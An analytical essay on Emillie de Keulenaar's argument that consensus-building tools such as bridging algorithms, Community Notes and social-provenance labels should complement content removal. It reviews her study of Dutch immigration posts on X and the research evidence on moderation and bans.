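# Emillie de Keulenaar on bridging and context as alternatives to removing online content

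## De Keulenaar's argument against relying on removal

Online platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and X (called Twitter until 2023) moderate content by deleting posts, suspending accounts and limiting how widely posts are seen. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives them duties on illegal content, transparency and systemic risks. Emillie de Keulenaar, who studies how platforms moderate speech, thinks removal is hard to sustain for the many posts that are contested but not extreme. She argues that the public needs some way to deliberate about speech norms before anyone enforces them. She thinks platforms could help by showing where people agree, where they disagree and which communities a post comes from.

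The University of Groningen's staff page, *E.V. (Emillie Victoria) de Keulenaar, MA*, lists her as a doctoral candidate from 2021 and as a research consultant to the UN's peacebuilding department from 2020. By October 2025 she listed her affiliation as the University of Copenhagen. Her interest in mediation predates most of her work on platform rules. In 2019 she published a short piece proposing a "dialogue-driven approach" to online misinformation.

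### Removal, demotion and adjudication

Suppose someone posts on X that the asylum seekers in Ter Apel, the Dutch village with the country's main reception centre, are all *gelukzoekers* (fortune hunters) and should go home. X can respond with removal, which means deleting the post or suspending the author's account (deplatforming). It can also leave the post up but demote it, ranking it lower in feeds, replies and search results so that fewer people see it. Users who suspect this has happened to them call it shadow banning.

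De Keulenaar uses "adjudication" to mean moderation in which a platform or another authority rules on what is true or acceptable. She contrasts it with consensus-building moderation, which looks for agreement among users who differ. An example would be a note with asylum figures under the Ter Apel post that both supporters and opponents of immigration had rated as helpful. Demotion falls between the two, because the platform still makes a judgement but nobody has to draw a fixed line. De Keulenaar calls it "norm-agnostic" because a post's visibility can change with what the public will tolerate at the time.

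### Twitter's changing rules, and the people it banned

*Modulating moderation* (De Keulenaar, Magalhães and Ganesh, 2023) traces how Twitter came to rely on demotion. It compares archived copies of Twitter's rules on hateful and abusive content from 2006 to 2022, then examines what happened to actual tweets. *After deplatforming* (De Keulenaar, Alves dos Santos Junior and colleagues, 2023) describes that second step. The researchers collected tweets linked to the 2020 US election and to online slurs, and recorded which ones Twitter had demoted, flagged or removed, and which had returned after a temporary suspension.

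Twitter moderated very little in its early years. De Keulenaar recounts in "From Twitter to X", her chapter for Rogers (2025), *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms*, that in 2010 it described itself as an "aggressively open company" and left users to judge what was acceptable. From about 2016, under pressure from governments and from all sides of public debate, it wrote more and more policies against particular harms and enforced them with deletions and suspensions. By 2020 it had added milder tools, such as ranking a tweet lower or hiding it behind a click, and a strike system that let suspended users return.

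The milder tools suited speech whose acceptability can change. In *Classes of Content in Content Moderation Approaches*, the media scholar Axel Bruns (2023) reports that the speakers in a talk about the study sorted objectionable content into three classes. "Ugly" content, such as terrorist propaganda, is always off limits, partly because governments and international bodies define it. "Bad" content, such as hate speech, is what the platform's own policies forbid. "Variable" content may count as a problem today and be acceptable later, when the government, the owner or the political mood changes. Demotion fits this last class well, since a platform can reverse it without announcing anything. The researchers called the result "normative plasticity", meaning that Twitter had built a system that could accommodate a change in norms. This leaves open who should decide when a norm has changed,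 a decision Twitter ended up making for itself during the pandemic.

De Keulenaar, Kisjes and colleagues (2023) studied that episode in the chapter "Twitter as accidental authority". They followed claims about COVID-19 treatments, transmission and prevention made by official sources and the people who replied to them. Twitter became an authority, flagging posts among other measures, because health organisations and heads of state could not keep agreeing among themselves, let alone with their audiences. The later argument about deliberation starts from this observation. When a platform rules on a question that the public and its institutions still dispute, it has no agreed norm to cite when people object.

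People who objected could also leave. Her thesis outline at the University of Groningen lists a 2021 article and a 2022 conference study on users YouTube had banned. Many set up on rival video sites such as BitChute and Rumble while keeping ties to YouTube. De Keulenaar calls these spaces counter-spheres because they compete with mainstream platforms, partly by allowing what those platforms forbid.

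In a study of the 2022 Brazilian election, De Keulenaar and colleagues monitored five platforms, with a dataset that included about 3.5 million tweets and 193,482 YouTube videos. Supporters of a military coup swapped tips for getting round moderation, wrote "fr4ud" for "fraud", and moved plans for the attacks of 8 January 2023 on public buildings in Brasília between Facebook, Telegram, Rumble and other services. The researchers concluded that moderation by any single platform is ineffective on a larger scale and urged platforms to think of moderation as balancing a long-term dialogue between opposing political voices.

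The Brazilian case is imperfect support for that advice. The same study found that the American platforms mostly acted against election disinformation and left calls for a military coup online, although Brazilian law has safeguards against inciting one. That looks as much like a failure to remove the right content as a failure of removal itself. The migration studies show that banned users regroup, but they do not measure how much of their audience those users lose. Other researchers have evidence on this point that favours removal.

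De Keulenaar has nonetheless kept this view. In *PlatGovNet2025 Summary*, a conference report written in 2026, de Keulenaar and Liu attribute the weakness of coordinated bans to supply and demand, since people want the banned material and some platform will carry it. They write that only formal state intervention could get around this, and ask how a state would enforce its rules once the demand has become normal.

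### From contested norms to a "buffer zone"

In her contribution to Guarna, de Keulenaar and colleagues (2025), *Histories and Ruptures in Platform Governance*, de Keulenaar uses these findings to argue about what regulators can expect of removal. She begins with what she calls a "demarcation problem": someone has to fix the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable speech, but people disagree about where it lies, both between and within countries and over time. Social media made this harder by giving prominence to many people whom newspapers and broadcasters would once have left out. The norms behind the DSA grew out of Europe's determination after the Second World War not to let discriminatory language become normal again. Many users today do not share that history or do not draw the same lesson from it.

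A ruling from above therefore imposes a norm on people who never accepted it. In the chapter, de Keulenaar describes a double problem of legitimacy. Private companies have acquired, more or less by accident, the power to decide what circulates, and they apply norms negotiated by an obscure network of lawyers, officials and campaigners. Meanwhile, the political movements that object to those norms have grown, partly on the same platforms. She points to current opposition to European speech rules in both European and American politics, and to Meta's 2025 decision to drop its American fact-checking programme.

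De Keulenaar also describes a loose network of developers and academics who want to redesign platforms, starting from the premise that removal works on posts only after people have written them. If the feed gives the Ter Apel post attention because it makes people angry, deleting it leaves the next author with the same incentive. De Keulenaar seems to share this worry, since in her conclusions she doubts that hiding the worst posts makes sense in an environment built to maximise engagement.

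She concludes that removing contested speech "without a buffer zone for public deliberation", and without at least some consensus-building, may continue to produce resistance and may eventually threaten the legitimacy of the DSA as a whole. The buffer zone could be a public forum where users debate which norms a platform should adopt and reach some temporary agreement. Enforcement would follow this debate and be cushioned by it. She bases this model on how norms against discriminatory language took hold through decades of public argument after the war and after the civil rights movements. Laws and platform rules drew on those norms.

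The chapter offers something close to a natural experiment on whether agreement makes rules last. Within months of Elon Musk's takeover in October 2022, Twitter had removed or narrowed many of its contested rules. It dropped its COVID-19 policy, stopped penalising misleading claims about election results, and cut the list of marginalised groups from its hateful conduct policy. Its rules on child sexual exploitation and terrorist organisations stayed much the same. De Keulenaar observes that the rules that survived are defined by law or based on widespread disapproval. This fits her thesis, but it does not separate the effect of agreement from that of the law, since fear of prosecution would keep a ban on child abuse material in place whatever users thought.

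It is also unclear how much deliberation could reduce the resistance, some of which comes from platform owners. De Keulenaar describes how Musk used X to campaign for Donald Trump and to back the leader of the German party AfD, and how Mark Zuckerberg recast Meta's quarrel with Brussels as a defence of free speech against European censorship. If Dutch or German users agreed on a norm in a forum, that would not obviously change what either man wants. De Keulenaar does not test in the chapter whether people accept a removal more readily after a public debate about the rule behind it, and relies on the historical comparison for that causal claim.

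De Keulenaar's argument concerns only "variable" content, which she describes as content that is not extreme, and she says consensus-building may complement moderation. Some descriptions of her work go further. ZeMKI, University of Bremen's *Session 16 of "Behind the Scenes" Online Talk Series* (2025), a notice for one of her talks, presents the new techniques as "alternatives to suspension, demotion and flagging". In the chapter, these techniques come before and alongside adjudication.

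The rest of the volume gives good reason for the restriction. Other contributors found adults collecting pictures of children on Instagram and a thriving drug trade on Telegram, and Rogers, the editor, is left with the impression that platforms need to exercise tighter control. He still calls de Keulenaar's question about sustainability the "more politically urgent" one.

### The study of Dutch posts about immigration

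In 2023, Linda Yaccarino, then chief executive of X, summed up the company's policy as demoting what is "lawful but awful" and deleting what is unlawful. De Keulenaar used Dutch posts about immigration to test whether X did this. She chose immigration because it is hard to moderate. The Netherlands has a long-standing concern with keeping hateful language out of the debate, but also a strong public wish to have that debate.

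She searched X every day for 19 Dutch terms, most of them neutral words such as *migrant*, *vluchteling* (refugee) and *asielzoeker* (asylum seeker). The chapter describes the period as one month, but the dates it gives, 25 September to 10 October 2024, cover 16 days. The searches returned 23,071 posts. A language model sorted them by attitude, and de Keulenaar checked the results by hand. Of the posts, 14,049 were against immigration or immigrants, 2,986 were in favour, 4,442 were neutral, and the rest were classed as "other". An automated classifier made by OpenAI also gave each post a "hate score" between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the text is to be hateful.

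If X demotes hateful posts, those with high scores should appear lower in the search results. De Keulenaar looked at the first hundred results.

| Hate score | Average rank | Average views | Number of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 49.77 | 14,283 | 5,290 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 49.17 | 5,849 | 1,330 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 50.45 | 4,248 | 824 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 51.39 | 4,921 | 693 |

The most hateful group ranks, on average, less than two places below the least hateful one. Shuffling a hundred results at random would give every group an average rank of about 50.5, so these figures are close to what one would see if the score had no bearing on rank. The correlation between score and rank is 0.008, practically zero. The score correlates more strongly with views, at −0.16, but a few very popular posts account for much of the gap in average views. On a logarithmic scale, which reduces the effect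 of those posts, a typical post had about 180 views in the least hateful group and about 120 in the most hateful. De Keulenaar concludes that demotion works as intended "but modestly", which overstates its effect on search rank.

To study removal, de Keulenaar rechecked the 1,392 posts with a score of 0.80 or more on 20 February 2025 and found that 142 were no longer available. Their authors had deleted 20 and restricted access to 5. The other 117 were gone without a stated reason, so X removed at most about 8% of the high-scoring posts, and probably fewer, since some authors may have closed their accounts. De Keulenaar read the missing posts and those still online and found no difference in substance between them. Both groups included explicit slurs, such as "Muslim scum".

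These findings have several limits. X detects hate speech with a system from Sprinklr and says that it defines hate speech narrowly, so OpenAI's classifier may have flagged posts that X never meant to demote. De Keulenaar studied search results because feeds differ from user to user, but X also demotes posts elsewhere. Recency and engagement also affect rank. And because the findings cover a single topic in one fairly small language, they are weak evidence of how X treats hateful posts in English. They do support the modest conclusion that someone searching X for Dutch posts on immigration in the autumn of 2024 would have found the hateful ones about as easily as the rest, and that those that disappeared followed no rule an outsider could identify.

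De Keulenaar argues that because most of the posts are hostile to immigration, hateful language is hard to tell apart from legitimate but inflammatory debate, and removing it "would exclude a significant portion of public debate". That looks too strong given her own figures. About 61% of the posts opposed immigration, but only 1,775 of them, around 8%, scored above 0.75, and more than two thirds scored below 0.25. By this classifier's scores, most opposition to immigration is not hateful, and a platform could remove the posts above 0.75 while leaving nearly all of the argument in place. The difficulty she describes is real for the 5,600 or so posts that scored between 0.25 and 0.75, many of which reasonable moderators would disagree about.

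### Six recommendations

De Keulenaar ends the chapter with European policy proposals that concern platform design and leave the DSA's takedown rules unchanged.

1. Public bodies should pay for regular workshops, perhaps every quarter, where developers, people experienced in running civic dialogue and informed members of the public work out alternative algorithms together.
2. Those taking part should deliberate about which civic values platforms ought to build in, such as pluralism, social context or bridging, which means giving prominence to content that people on different sides of a divide approve of.
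3. Developers should turn the chosen values into features. Her examples are labels based on a post's "social provenance", rankings that bring up views from across a divide, and tools for starting collaborations between communities.
4. A public repository should collect the resulting tools, so that others can add them to decentralised networks such as Mastodon and Bluesky, use them in new platforms or write them into public design conventions.
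5. Lawmakers should develop legal frameworks that require or reward "prosocial" design, with public broadcasting as a precedent.
6. Schools and media should explain to the public how algorithms can carry civic values.

Much of the third item comes from *Prosocial Media*, a 2025 design proposal by Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, with de Keulenaar as one of six authors. In the fourth, the boldest on the list, she suggests that design conventions could become law, for example through a rule that every platform must use at least one bridging algorithm in its recommendation system. Her abstract for the panel by Guarna and colleagues, later in 2025, has a milder version, in which the DSA could recommend such features, much as a government puts up road signs beside the basic rules of traffic. The abstract's list also includes an item missing from the chapter's six, spaces where ordinary users can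 agree on what platforms should and should not moderate. This is the closest she comes to specifying the buffer zone. The workshops in the chapter would reach developers, practitioners and an already informed public, but the resistance she worries about comes from a much wider public.

A legal duty to bridge would need a definition of bridging, and de Keulenaar acknowledges that none is settled. On X, Community Notes attaches a user-written note to a post once raters who usually disagree find the note helpful. In her view, this system rests on a simplification, because it uses one formula among thousands of possible models of consensus. In her Dutch data, most of its notes never gathered enough agreement to appear. If the law asked only for "at least one" such algorithm, each platform could pick the formula that least disrupted its business, unless the workshops and conventions had already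 narrowed the choice.

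## How bridging and context labels work, and what Weyl and Tang add

De Keulenaar's recommendations draw on three tools that people often conflate. Bridging promotes content that both sides of a divide approve of. Balancing gives each relevant community's views a fair share of attention, including where they conflict. A social provenance label leaves a post where it is and shows readers which communities widely accept it and which are divided over it.

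In the Ter Apel debate, bridging might move up a post saying that nobody should have to sleep outside the reception centre, if supporters and opponents of immigration both liked it. Balancing might put a well-liked argument for closing the centre next to a well-liked one for keeping it open. A label on the *gelukzoekers* post might say that it is popular with opponents of immigration and that the Dutch as a whole are divided over it.

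Weyl and colleagues acknowledge in *Prosocial Media* that bridging and balancing compete for space, because attention that goes to common ground is not available for conflicting views. Labels take up almost no space, but they need information that platforms often lack. A post with 5,000 likes from one community may have angered everyone else or never reached them, and platforms can't tell which from the likes alone. The six authors therefore want platforms to record disapproval too, through a thumbs-down button or a model that infers offence from comments and viewing habits.

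Weyl, Tang and Mchangama propose the labels "shared ground" and "different perspectives" in *Building A Prosocial Media Ecosystem*, a popular essay based on the joint paper. At one point they apply the second label to posts that do well mainly within a niche. This blurs the distinction between niche posts and divisive ones, since a post about repairing old tractors can be popular in a niche without anyone disagreeing with it.

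### Why it matters what others believe

The case for labels rests on two mistakes people make about what others think. Someone whose feed is full of posts from one circle may think everybody agrees with them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect. People may also keep quiet about a view because they wrongly think few others hold it. This is called pluralistic ignorance, and it can persist even when most people privately share the view.

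Suppose most residents of Ter Apel want a smaller reception centre but dislike insults aimed at the people housed in it. Each resident assumes the neighbours approve of the insults, so nobody objects. If a researcher sent every household the true figures, each resident would know what the others think. But before speaking up, a resident also wants to know whether the neighbours will back her, and that depends on what they believe about everyone else. Announcing the figures in the village hall would solve this problem, because all the residents would hear them and see the others hearing them.

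Philosophers and game theorists call this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Weyl and his five co-authors take the idea from the philosopher David Lewis and the game theorist Robert Aumann. They want a label to work like the announcement in the hall, so that members of a community see it and know that the others see it too. They accept that literal common knowledge is too strict a standard to meet, so they aim for an approximation.

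Even this approximation would work only if users noticed the small label, believed it, and expected others to believe it. The label would also have to be accurate. If a platform inferred what "the Dutch" agree on from the few users who react to political posts, its label could itself spread a false consensus. The authors suggest that platforms test labels by measuring whether people's guesses about each other become more accurate.

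### How Polis scores a statement

Polis, a consultation platform launched in 2014, is an early example of bridging. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's. The software sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes and looks for statements with high agreement in every group. For two groups, it multiplies the share of group A that agrees with a statement by the share of group B that agrees, as described in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026).

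In an invented example, two groups of equal size respond to two statements about Ter Apel. "The centre should close" has the support of 90% of group A and 30% of group B. "The centre should not take in more people than it has beds" has the support of 60% of group A and 55% of group B.

| Statement | Group A | Group B | Overall support | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The centre should close | 90% | 30% | 60% | 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27 |
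| No more people than beds | 60% | 55% | 57.5% | 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 |

The second statement wins although fewer people support it overall. Because the scores are multiplied, low support in one group greatly lowers the total score, however enthusiastic the other group is.

Weyl and his co-authors describe the rule as "largely ad hoc". One reasonable alternative is to score a statement by its support in the least supportive group. The two rules can rank statements differently. A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other beats one with 65% in both if we multiply the figures (0.48 against 0.42), but loses if we take the lower figure (0.50 against 0.65). In the Polis data used for *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity*, the two scores track each other closely, so the choice may not matter much with two groups.

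With many groups it matters more, because the lowest-group rule gives each of them something like a veto. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) reports that a dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders ran into this problem. If the organisers also divided participants by age, gender and religiosity, a statement that bridged the main conflict could fail because one subgroup was predicted, perhaps wrongly, to reject it. The researchers therefore also accepted statements that scored well under a version of the Community Notes formula. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) offers a formula that can be adjusted between ordinary overall agreement and the lowest-group rule. Choosing a setting means deciding how far a dissenting minority can hold up everyone else. That is a political decision, which lends some support to de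 Keulenaar's wish to have the public discuss it.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity* tested the worry that bridging favours statements so vague that nobody could object to them. It found no positive association in Polis data between how ambiguous a statement was and how well it bridged the two groups.

### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes works without opinion groups. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original version, which they built at Twitter. Raters mark a note as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0), and the model tries to predict each of these ratings from four parts:

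**predicted rating = baseline + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)**

The baseline is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful. The rater intercept measures how lenient a rater is. The two factors place the rater and the note on a single line of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The note intercept is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for the other terms, and it determines whether the note appears.

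In a simplified case, half the raters are at +1 on the line and half are at −1. All are equally lenient, so their intercepts are zero, and the baseline is 0.4. This makes it easy to work out the values that reproduce the ratings.

| Note | Raters at +1 | Raters at −1 | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked by one side | Helpful | Unhelpful | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Liked by both | Helpful | Helpful | 0 | 0.6 |
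| Disliked by both | Unhelpful | Unhelpful | 0 | −0.4 |

For the one-sided note, the model predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for raters at +1 and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for raters at −1. Viewpoint explains most of this note's popularity, so its intercept is only 0.1. The intercept of the note both sides like is higher because it accounts for all of that note's appeal. In the 2022 system, a note counted as helpful at 0.40 or above and as not helpful at −0.08 or below, and anything in between needed more ratings. Only the note liked by both sides would have appeared under the post.

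A large majority of raters can like a note without it being published. If 90 raters at +1 like a note and 10 at −1 dislike it, its intercept is still only about 0.1. Under Birdwatch's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful, that note would have qualified.

The case is harder when only one side has rated the note. If everyone at +1 likes it and nobody at −1 has voted, the 0.6 of popularity could go to the intercept, the factor or some of each. Wojcik and colleagues dealt with this by penalising large values as they fitted the model, five times as heavily for intercepts (0.15) as for factors (0.03). The total penalty is smallest with about 0.1 in the intercept and 0.5 in the factor, the same result as if the other side had disliked the note. In effect, the model treats the note as partisan until people on the other side also like it.

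The line is calculated from past ratings, without labels for who is left-wing or right-wing, and reflects whatever division best explains those ratings. A second dimension improved the predictions only slightly (the error fell from 0.076 to 0.073), so the researchers kept one. Their raters were all in the United States, and a single line may fit a two-party country better than it fits the Netherlands.

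After a first round of scoring, the system also dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, and those who had written poorly rated notes. These filters removed about half of the raters and ratings. They were meant to keep out careless and malicious users, but they would also have removed people who sincerely and often disagreed with the results.

De Keulenaar writes in her chapter that Community Notes clusters users by their rating history, with an algorithm first developed by Polis. This is not quite right. Wojcik and colleagues discuss Polis as an earlier example of bridging and contrast it with their own method, which places people along a continuous line without needing to group them. A platform using Polis can therefore tell its users that group A and group B agree on a statement, but a note intercept of 0.6 does not identify any communities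 and so could not supply a provenance label.

X has since added further steps between the score and publication. According to documentation X updated in March 2025, every note that qualifies waits at least 30 minutes while more ratings come in. A second model predicts whether the note will later lose its helpful status, based on signs such as a sudden burst of ratings or the reception of other notes on the same post. If the model predicts that it will, the note can wait up to 180 minutes. The final decision still depends on the original kind of scoring. The delay should prevent notes from appearing and then vanishing, but it also leaves a fast-moving post without context for longer.

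Meta has also rolled out its own version of the method on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026.

### The "Prosocial Media" proposal

Community Notes doesn't change the rest of the feed, including how prominently it shows posts that make people angry. In *Prosocial Media*, Glen Weyl, Luke Thorburn, Emillie de Keulenaar, Jacob Mchangama, Divya Siddarth and Audrey Tang propose rebuilding the feed itself. Weyl is an economist at Microsoft Research, and Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister.

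The proposal takes its principles from American journalism. In 1942 Henry Luce, the founder of *Time* magazine, asked Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago, to convene a commission on the freedom and responsibilities of the press. Luce and other media leaders feared that the press would lose its freedom because of the war. The commission's 1947 report set out five principles, which the six authors condense into three. The press should separate news from opinion, treat as news what a diverse society can agree on, and represent divisive opinions in a balanced way. The proposal adapts the second principle as bridging and the third as balancing.

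An editor in 1947 could picture one national audience. The authors replace that single audience with overlapping communities, an idea they take from the sociologist Georg Simmel, who described a person's identity as the intersection of the social circles they belong to. One user might be a resident of Groningen, a trade union member and a Catholic. A post could unite one of these communities while dividing another, and its labels would show this. The authors imagine "Americans agree on" for a bridging post and "Americans are debating" for a divisive one, with a link to the main arguments on each side. A post that a user's own communities disagree about could carry that user's picture and a sign of conflict.

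To rank posts, the platform would first score each post in each community by multiplying the community's interest in the post by the higher of the post's bridging and divisiveness scores. The platform would then add up a post's scores across a user's communities, weighted by how devoted the user is to each community and by a separate weight that the community sets and pays for. It would also add a similar term for the user as an individual.

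Suppose our user gives 60% of her devotion to Groningen and 40% to the union, and only two posts are available. A post about Ter Apel scores 0.72 in the Groningen community and 0 in the union. A post about wages scores 0.40 in the union and 0 in Groningen. If we ignore the individual term and give both communities a weight of 1, the Ter Apel post totals 0.43 and the wages post 0.16, so the wages post gets about 27% of her attention. If the union triples its weight, the wages post's total rises to 0.48 and its share to 53%.

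Communities such as churches, companies and local governments would pay for the posts that bring their members together, and users could subscribe to have more weight given to posts that bridge their own communities. The platform and the people who wrote the posts would receive the payments. Advertisers would need the consent of the community or user they wanted to reach, and would often address a whole community instead of tracking individuals. The authors compare this to classic campaigns such as "Share a Coke", which worked partly because everyone knew that others had seen them.

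The formula is closer to current feeds than this description suggests. It still multiplies every score by interest, which gives posts that grab attention an advantage. Because it uses the higher of the two scores, a very divisive post can rank as high as one that everybody likes. The platform would match each divisive post with one from the other side where it could, but the ranking does not guarantee that a reader sees both.

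The authors would keep removal, and they accept that every platform has to act against gross violations such as fraud, incitement to violence and intimate images posted without consent. For much of the rest, they would let communities set their own rules, roughly as Reddit does with its topic forums. They call the whole design speculative and untested, and warn that stronger social ties can serve bad ends. In Weimar Germany, the Nazi party tended to grow faster where people belonged to more clubs and associations.

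### Plurality and Taiwan

Weyl and Tang call the philosophy behind this "plurality", which is also the title of their book. They think a society can organise and use the differences between groups, through cooperation that does not require everyone to become alike. *Prosocial Media* also calls this philosophy "coherent pluralism". Its six authors say earlier bridging systems looked for agreement within a single audience, spectrum or conversation. They propose looking for it in many overlapping communities at once and showing people where they stand in each.

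Plurality also affects how votes count. If a group's weight grows with the square root of its size, a group of 10,000 counts ten times as much as a group of 100, instead of a hundred times. The argument is that members of a group tend to share the same errors, so each extra member adds less new information. Gitcoin, a system for funding open-source software, already uses a rule of this kind, and Weyl and Tang apply the same principle in their proposed bridging score.

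Taiwan is their main example of the philosophy in practice. In 2014 protesters occupied the national legislature for three weeks over a trade agreement with China. Tang, then active in the civic technology movement g0v, used digital tools to help the opposing sides agree on a coherent set of demands, which the government adopted. Tang later joined the cabinet with the job of expanding the use of such tools. Polis helped the Taiwanese find compromises on issues including technology regulation and marriage equality. Weyl and colleagues credit these efforts with dozens of new laws and with making Taiwan one of the least socially polarised places in the world.

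Tang is describing Tang's own work, and the larger claims need more support than the essay gives them. Polis plausibly helped people find a compromise on a particular law. The evidence for a wider effect is a 2022 international study in which young Taiwanese ranked first in the world for confidence in their ability to take part in civic life. Their schools, a successful protest movement and the shared threat from China could all have contributed to that confidence.

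The settings also differ. People join a Polis consultation to discuss a particular question, and a government may be waiting for the answer, whereas people scrolling through X have not agreed to deliberate about anything. De Keulenaar's "buffer zone" is closer to the Taiwanese consultations, while most of *Prosocial Media* is about social media feeds.

### Public institutions or a better business model

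De Keulenaar uses the same vocabulary in her chapter in Rogers and in the paper she wrote with Weyl, Tang and the others, but she looks to different people to act in each. In the chapter she turns to public institutions and lawmakers. In the joint paper the six authors address platform designers and try to show them a way to make money. They suggest that LinkedIn start with a client company that wants its divisions to understand each other better, that X or Threads test labels and bridging with a few communities, and that TikTok show users which communities it thinks they belong to. When they discuss law, they mostly consider whether the design would comply with existing rules on advertising and personal data.

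The essay by Weyl, Tang and Mchangama is further from de Keulenaar's position. They equate content moderation with censorship and present their design as an alternative to relying on government mandates. De Keulenaar, who did not write the essay, wants consensus-building to support the DSA. The two approaches could still work together, since a law might push a platform to try something its shareholders would not. But if communities were unwilling to pay for bridging, the joint paper's business case would fail and de Keulenaar's argument for public funding would be stronger.

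### What the authors would have AI do

Weyl and colleagues would use AI mainly to find the communities. A platform could draw on who follows whom, which groups people have joined, what they like and watch, and what they write or say. Older statistical methods can handle the first few kinds of evidence. Language models can also read comments and answer questions such as whether a view is widely accepted among Dutch farmers. Weyl and colleagues warn that such models are opaque and make things up, so a platform would have to check their answers rigorously against other models or methods. An error would be serious in a provenance label, because the label could create the misunderstanding it was supposed to correct.

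A second use is summarising what people think. Talk to the City, a tool launched in 2023 by the AI Objectives Institute, sorts citizens' recorded contributions into arguments and describes each in ordinary language. Users can then talk to a model that represents a cluster of opinion. Anno Takahiro used related methods in his 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo. Voters could send in ideas by video or telephone, or discuss them with his avatar. Anno, who had been politically unknown about a month earlier, won more than 150,000 votes.

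AI can also draft statements of common ground. The joint paper cites a wave of research since 2023 in which language models identify statements that people with different views might accept, or write new ones. This changes what bridging means, because Polis and the original Birdwatch could only promote something a participant had already written. A model can propose a compromise that nobody had thought of, or one that reads well but misstates what each side wants. The authors warn about invented answers on provenance and social context, but they do not work out a comparable check for drafted compromises.

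They also caution against taking any computer model of a community at face value, since there are thousands of ways to define one. In her chapter, de Keulenaar makes much the same point about formulas for consensus. She uses AI to classify posts but otherwise says little about it. She mentions in passing that developers are building bridging into language models, and adds "(and/or AI)" when she introduces her recommendations on platform regulation.

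## The case for keeping removal, and doubts about consensus

### Harm during the debate

A public debate about a norm can take months or years, and the posts stay online while it goes on. A family in the Ter Apel reception centre may have to read "Muslim scum" while Dutch users debate the phrase. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2026) reviews research suggesting that toxic language lowers users' well-being, discourages people from joining discussions and silences minorities more than others. The harm from De Keulenaar's buffer zone therefore falls mostly on the people under attack.

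Rogers raises a related worry in the introduction to the volume that contains her chapter. He notes that Community Notes is more transparent than demotion but leaves much more "in plain view". Several of his contributors want platforms to be stricter. Marloes Geboers and Marcus Bösch looked at TikTok videos that used two hateful sounds, "Turk, Turk" and "Ticks", and found that most of the videos were still online months later, despite TikTok's policy against hate speech.

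Marc Tuters makes a similar case about Amazon's bookshop. Amazon used to sell *The Turner Diaries*, a white supremacist novel, with a note about its historical significance, but removed it after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Tuters started from a neo-Nazi reading list and followed Amazon's "also bought" recommendations to *Imperium*, a book that presents the Holocaust as a hoax, which was on sale without any warning. He wants Amazon to bring back some moderation. His evidence also supports de Keulenaar's argument, because much of what he finds missing is a warning, which is a form of context. And a search for *The Turner Diaries* still brought up *The Anarchist Cookbook* and the Unabomber's manifesto, apparently because Amazon had kept the book's place in its recommendation system after deleting the book itself.

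De Keulenaar replies that she would keep removal for extreme content. That works for threats and incitement, which nobody needs to debate first. But a platform also needs a rule for contested posts until people have reached some agreement, and her six recommendations do not include one. Demotion is an obvious candidate.

She could also reply that removal was not protecting people. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, collected all 375 million public tweets from 21 September 2022, shortly before Musk's takeover. Native speakers labelled a sample of 540,000. About 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's own policy, and 80% of those, including violent ones, were still online five months later. With other differences between tweets held constant, hateful tweets were about as likely to disappear as neutral ones, while scams were 29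 percentage points more likely to disappear and adult content 17 points more likely.

The researchers think this shows a lack of effort. They simulated a system in which software ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much early engagement they get, and people review the highest-ranked tweets first. With the numbers of moderators Twitter reported, the system would have prevented about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% of that engagement in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Doing the same in German would have cost about $21 million, less than half the maximum fine under the German law then in force.

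This is a simulation that uses engagement as a proxy for the number of people who see a post. It is still a good answer to the claim that platforms cannot remove hate speech at scale, but it does less to answer de Keulenaar's point about legitimacy. Human annotators agreed only moderately on where hate speech begins, and agreed most about its extreme forms. More moderators would make the removal of the worst posts far more reliable, but for other posts they would still be enforcing a definition of hate speech that people dispute.

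### What bans achieve and what they cost

De Keulenaar's studies of migration to other platforms did not settle how much of their audience users keep after a ban. *The Big Ban Theory* (2026), which presents a dataset of moderation actions, cites a study that found that overall online attention to influencers fell after platforms banned them. After the far-right rally in Charlottesville in 2017, internet companies stopped serving white nationalist sites, and several of the main sites lost over half their traffic, according to an essay published by the Social Science Research Council. When Reddit banned a number of toxic communities in 2020, most of their users posted less or stopped, although some toxic users became more active, according to research summarised in *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025).

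Adding context does not seem to have this effect on an author's reach. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) studied 3,516 posts that received corrections through Community Notes between March and September 2024. The researchers tracked each author's follower count for 21 days around the post and used differences in when the notes appeared to isolate the notes' effect. They found no meaningful loss of followers.

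Committed groups are harder to get rid of. In October 2018 a man announced on Gab, a social network popular with the far right, that he was about to attack a synagogue in Pittsburgh, and then killed 11 people there. Gab went offline when its service providers dropped it, but it returned within about a week and has since built its own payment system. Other groups moved to Telegram, where outsiders cannot read their secret chats. *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion* (2026) cites a study of Parler, another network popular with the far right, which found that taking it offline did not reduce its users' activity on fringe sites.

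So bans seem to shrink audiences without breaking up the groups at the centre. That is a success if the aim is to keep ordinary users from stumbling on a white nationalist, and de Keulenaar's account gives it too little weight. Her scepticism looks justified, though, when the aim is to stop people from planning a coup.

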